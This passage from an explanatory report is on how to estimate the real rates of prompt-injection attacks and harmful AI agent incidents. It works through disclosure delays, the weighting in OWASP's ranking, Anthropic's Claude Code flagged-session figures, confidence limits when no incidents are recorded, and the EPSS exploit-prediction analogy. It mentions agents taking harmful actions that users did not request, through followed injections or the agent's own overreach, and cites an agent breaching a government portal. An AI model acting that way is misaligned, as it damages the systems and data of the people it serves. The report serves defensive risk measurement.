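| WorkOS | First access on October 25 | The company noticed on October 30, disclosed the breach on November 2 and gave the cause on November 6 | 5 to 12 days |
| Cline | Credential reportedly taken on January 27 | Unauthorised package appeared on February 17 | 3 weeks |
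| Australian Medicare portal, breached by an OpenAI agent | June 2026 | The government learned of it in September | About 3 months |

Recent incident counts are too low because incidents take time to become public. Suppose the delay averages three months and follows an exponential distribution, with many short delays and a few very long ones. If incidents occur evenly through a quarter, about 63% of them will still be unknown on its last day. A company that compared a correct estimate with that quarter's count would think it had overestimated the risk by a factor of nearly three.

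### Why prompt injection ranks first with few recorded incidents

In August 2026, OWASP (2026), a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, released a new list of the ten most serious risks for applications built on language models. Prompt injection ranked first, as it had in earlier editions. But *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reported that OWASP had also used incident data for the first time, and that prompt injection would not have made the list based on those data alone.

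OWASP collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI, and 6,639 had enough detail to classify. According to ReversingLabs, a security company, OWASP then combined these records with a vote by practitioners. The vote counted for three quarters of the result and the records for one quarter, because the project's leaders didn't want one noisy year of data to outweigh the judgement of hundreds of people.

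With these weights, incidents could hardly have moved prompt injection out of first place. If the vote and the incident data are each scored from 0 to 100, a risk with the maximum vote and no incidents would score 75 overall. A rival with the maximum incident score would need a vote score above about 67 to overtake it. The ranking is good evidence of what practitioners worry about, but it isn't independent evidence that they are right.

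OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect", meaning that security teams work hard to stop prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks reach the databases. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) treats the low count as a sign that the defences are working. The count can't establish this, because it would be just as low if nobody had attacked. If defences explain the low count, they should have blocked many serious attacks. AI companies could settle much of the question by publishing how many attempts to steal data or money their filters stop per million sessions.

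A sceptic could conclude from the same numbers that the real risk is low. Confirmed losses remain rare, even though people have warned about prompt injection for years and agents now read huge amounts of outside content. Recent agents also rarely follow unmodified injections from real web pages, which supports this view, at least for attacks that agents encounter by chance.

The opposite reading is that harm goes undetected or that attackers have not tried very hard yet. Web scans fit the second possibility, since they find malicious injections on only a tiny share of pages. Criminals may also still earn more by deceiving people, who are the main targets for now according to ThreatCluster's *Cybercriminals Exploit Adversarial Prompt Injection Techniques Against AI Defenses*. But interest is growing. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) reported that sellers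 on closed criminal forums were developing and advertising tools for indirect prompt injection. Prices start at about $150 a month, so a buyer would not need much money or, presumably, much skill.

If the incident rate is low because agents are hard to exploit, it should stay low even as criminals make more attempts. But it could rise quickly, with no change in the agents, if attackers have just been focused on other targets. Participants in the public competition broke all 13 models, which is a reason to take the possibility of a quick rise seriously for targeted attacks.

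Classification may also explain part of the low count. Prompt injection is a cause, while several other entries on the list, such as the disclosure of sensitive information, describe results. Someone could reasonably file EchoLeak under either heading, and the Cline case under prompt injection, excessive permissions or the software supply chain. Many of the records also describe flaws listed in vulnerability databases, with no evidence that anyone exploited them, so the number of such records depends on how many people search for flaws and report them.

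Misinformation had the opposite pattern, ranking near the bottom among practitioners but near the top in the incident record. One likely reason is that the person who receives a wrong answer can see it and easily report it. The two risks could have very different values of *d*, in which case their raw counts can't be compared.

### Serious harm in 6.3% of flagged sessions

Data from a company's own product can avoid some of these problems, because the company knows how much people use it. Anthropic's published figures for Claude Code, from May and June 2026, compare sessions in which users approved actions by hand with sessions in auto mode, where a filter checks the actions.

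Anthropic's safety systems had flagged the sessions for review. A language model graded each one on two scales from 0 to 10, one for the severity of any harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 means damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database. Harmful actions of severity 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions, compared with 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions.

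A reader could easily take this to mean that one in 16 Claude Code sessions ends in serious harm. But the percentages cover only flagged sessions, and Anthropic didn't publish how many sessions it flagged or what share of the total they were. The missing share changes the answer enormously:

| Share of manually approved sessions that get flagged | Harmful flagged sessions per million sessions |
|---|---|
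| 1 in 100 | 630 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6.3 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.063 |

Even the correct row would give only a lower limit if the grades are accurate, because some harmful sessions never get flagged.

The comparison between the modes has the same weakness. If the safety systems flag equal shares of both, manual approval is 2.6 times as risky per session. But auto-mode sessions may run longer and give the systems more to flag. If the systems flag 0.1% of manually approved sessions and 0.3% of auto-mode sessions, there would be 63 harmful flagged sessions per million with manual approval and 72 per million in auto mode, which reverses the ranking. Anthropic's other tests also favoured auto mode, so a reversal is not the most likely explanation, but these percentages can't rule it out.

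Mistakes by the grading model could have exaggerated or hidden the difference. If the model wrongly marked 2% of the harmless sessions in each group as harmful and missed no harmful ones, the true shares would be about 4.4% and 0.4%, making manual approval about 11 times as risky among flagged sessions. Users also chose their own mode, and the data include only accounts that agreed to let Anthropic use their data. Companies with valuable databases may be less likely to agree.

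The figures also can't confirm or refute an estimate of prompt injection risk. A harmful action that the user didn't request could result from an injection or from the agent's own overreach, and Anthropic doesn't separate the two.

None of the main public sources has all four ingredients of an incident rate:

| Source | Event | Count | Amount of use | Chance of being recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
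| AI Incident Database | Reported events involving AI, from many causes | Yes, with similar cases grouped | Missing | Missing |
| OECD monitor | Actual harm, separated from potential harm | Yes | Missing | Missing |
| OWASP collection | Flaws and harms together | 7,714 records | Missing | Missing |
| Unit 42 | Planted attacks, successful or not | Examples and shares, no total | Missing | Missing |
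| Anthropic | Serious harm that the user did not explicitly request | Percentages only | Flagged sessions only, number not given | Missing |

### What zero incidents can rule out

A company may have the amount of use and a clear definition but no recorded incidents. This still limits how high the true rate can be. If incidents occur at a rate *r* per session and each has a probability *d* of reaching the record, the chance of recording none in *N* independent sessions is

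P(no recorded incidents) = (1 − *dr*)ᴺ ≈ e^(−*dNr*)

To find the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%. Then *dNr* = −ln 0.05, which is very close to 3, and

*r* < 3 / (*dN*)

If the company notices every incident, *d* is 1, and a million sessions with no noticed incidents imply a rate below 3 per million. If it notices one in ten, the upper limit is 30 per million.

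The limit of 30 per million is too loose to test the earlier estimate of about one followed injection per million sessions. It is even above the top of the estimate's 90% range, which was 24 per million. If the estimate were exactly right, the company would expect to record 0.1 events and would have a 90% chance of recording none. If the true rate were ten times higher, the chance of recording none would still be 37%.

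The company would need 30 million sessions without a recorded event to bring the limit down to one per million, or three million if it detected every event. For malicious injections that agents follow by chance, the central estimate was only 0.015 per million. Lowering the limit to that level would take about two billion sessions without a recorded event at 10% detection. Large AI companies may have enough traffic for such a test, but a business with a few thousand users doesn't.

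A few recorded incidents loosen the limit further:

| Recorded incidents in a million sessions | Upper limit per million, if all are detected | Upper limit per million, if 10% are detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 30 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 47 |
| 5 | 10.5 | 105 |

The calculation assumes that sessions are independent, so the limit can be too low if they are not. In the Trajectory Labs test, no attack succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. Treating all 720 attempts as independent gives a limit of 0.42%, but if the ten repeats of each scenario add no information, the limit is ten times higher.

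One criminal campaign can affect thousands of real sessions in a day. A million sessions without an incident in the month before show only that the campaign had not started. An upper limit on the attack rate calculated from those sessions applies to the period in which the company collected the data, and to later periods only if attackers behave the same way.

Raising *d* from 10% to 50% lowers the limit as much as five times the traffic would, and is often cheaper. But the company has to know *d*. To estimate it, the company could stage harmless incidents, such as by having a test account's agent send a marked file to an outside address, and count how many its staff or software report. If they catch 20 of 200, *d* is about 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 15%. Using the lower end of that interval raises the limit for a million quiet sessions from 30 per million to about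 45. The staged incidents must resemble real ones, and the company has to measure *d* separately for each kind of harm, since a missing payment is much easier to notice than a copied email.

When a company has some incidents to count, two separate detection methods can help estimate the total. Suppose an audit of the logs finds 30 incidents, users report 10, and three incidents appear in both sets. Users reported three of the audit's 30, or 10%. If they also reported 10% of the incidents that the audit missed, their 10 reports imply a total of about 100, of which the company has found 37. If both methods tend to find the same obvious cases, the true total is higher.

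An incident rate also depends on how many attacks people launch, so a test of the agent itself has to count attacks as well as sessions. Suppose a company later searches its records and finds 2,000 real planted emails but no recorded harm, and tests show that the company detects half of all harmful outcomes. The end-to-end rate for such emails is then below 3/(0.5 × 2,000), or 0.3%, if the emails differ enough to count as independent. This tests the agent much more strongly than a million sessions in which nobody may have attacked it. The search must find failed and successful emails equally well, because a filter's own list of blocked emails would omit the ones that got through.

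### What exploit prediction did for software flaws

Software security once had a similar problem. Companies learn of far more flaws than they can fix at once, and for years many prioritized them by severity score, using the same industry standard that Nagaraja and Bahsi adapted for their attack trees. A severity score describes how bad a flaw could be and how easy it is to exploit, but it doesn't estimate whether anyone will try to exploit it.

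The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) directly estimates the probability that somebody will attempt to exploit a software flaw within the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of security teams, publishes a daily score for every flaw in the public CVE list. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version, a model trained on exploitation attempts that security companies' sensors had detected on real networks. The model predicts new attempts from properties such as the flaw's age, the maker of the software, and whether attack code is publicly available. FIRST released a fourth version in March 2025.

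FIRST compared the third version with severity scores, using attempts recorded in the 30 days after October 1, 2023:

| Rule for choosing which flaws to fix | Flaws selected | Exploited flaws caught | Selected flaws that attackers tried to exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of at least 7 out of 10 | 57.4% | 82.2% | 4.0% |
| EPSS score of at least 10% | 2.7% | 63.2% | 65.2% |

A company following the severity rule would fix 5,740 out of 10,000 flaws, including about 230 that attackers tried to exploit. With the EPSS rule, it would fix 270, including about 175 that attackers tried to exploit. The severity rule catches more of the exploited flaws, but only because it selects more than half of all flaws. A company could lower the EPSS threshold to catch more, but it would then have more flaws to fix.

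A benchmark's attack success rate resembles a severity score, since it describes what happens once somebody attacks. The history of EPSS suggests that field data can predict which attacks people will attempt much better than severity can. Anyone with the data can also check EPSS's predictions. Among flaws with a score of 10%, attackers should try to exploit about one in ten over the next month. If they try to exploit one in three, the model needs correcting.

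EPSS has limits that a version for agents would share. It predicts attempts, not whether they succeed or how much damage they do. A score of 10% means a 10% chance of an attempt against anyone whose systems the sensors can observe, so a particular company's risk may be far lower or higher. The model also learns only from attacks that the sensors recognise. FIRST advises users who have direct evidence of exploitation to rely on that instead of the score.

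Prompt injection lacks much of what made EPSS possible. Every flaw in the CVE list has a number, so sensors in different companies can report attempts against the same flaw. EchoLeak has a CVE number, but most injections do not depend on a specific flaw that a patch removes, and an attacker can reword them endlessly. To build a similar system, AI companies would first have to agree on how to group injections, for instance by channel, method and goal, and then share daily counts of each group in their traffic. Some of the sensors already exist, such as the classifier in the browser agent that Chen and colleagues studied.
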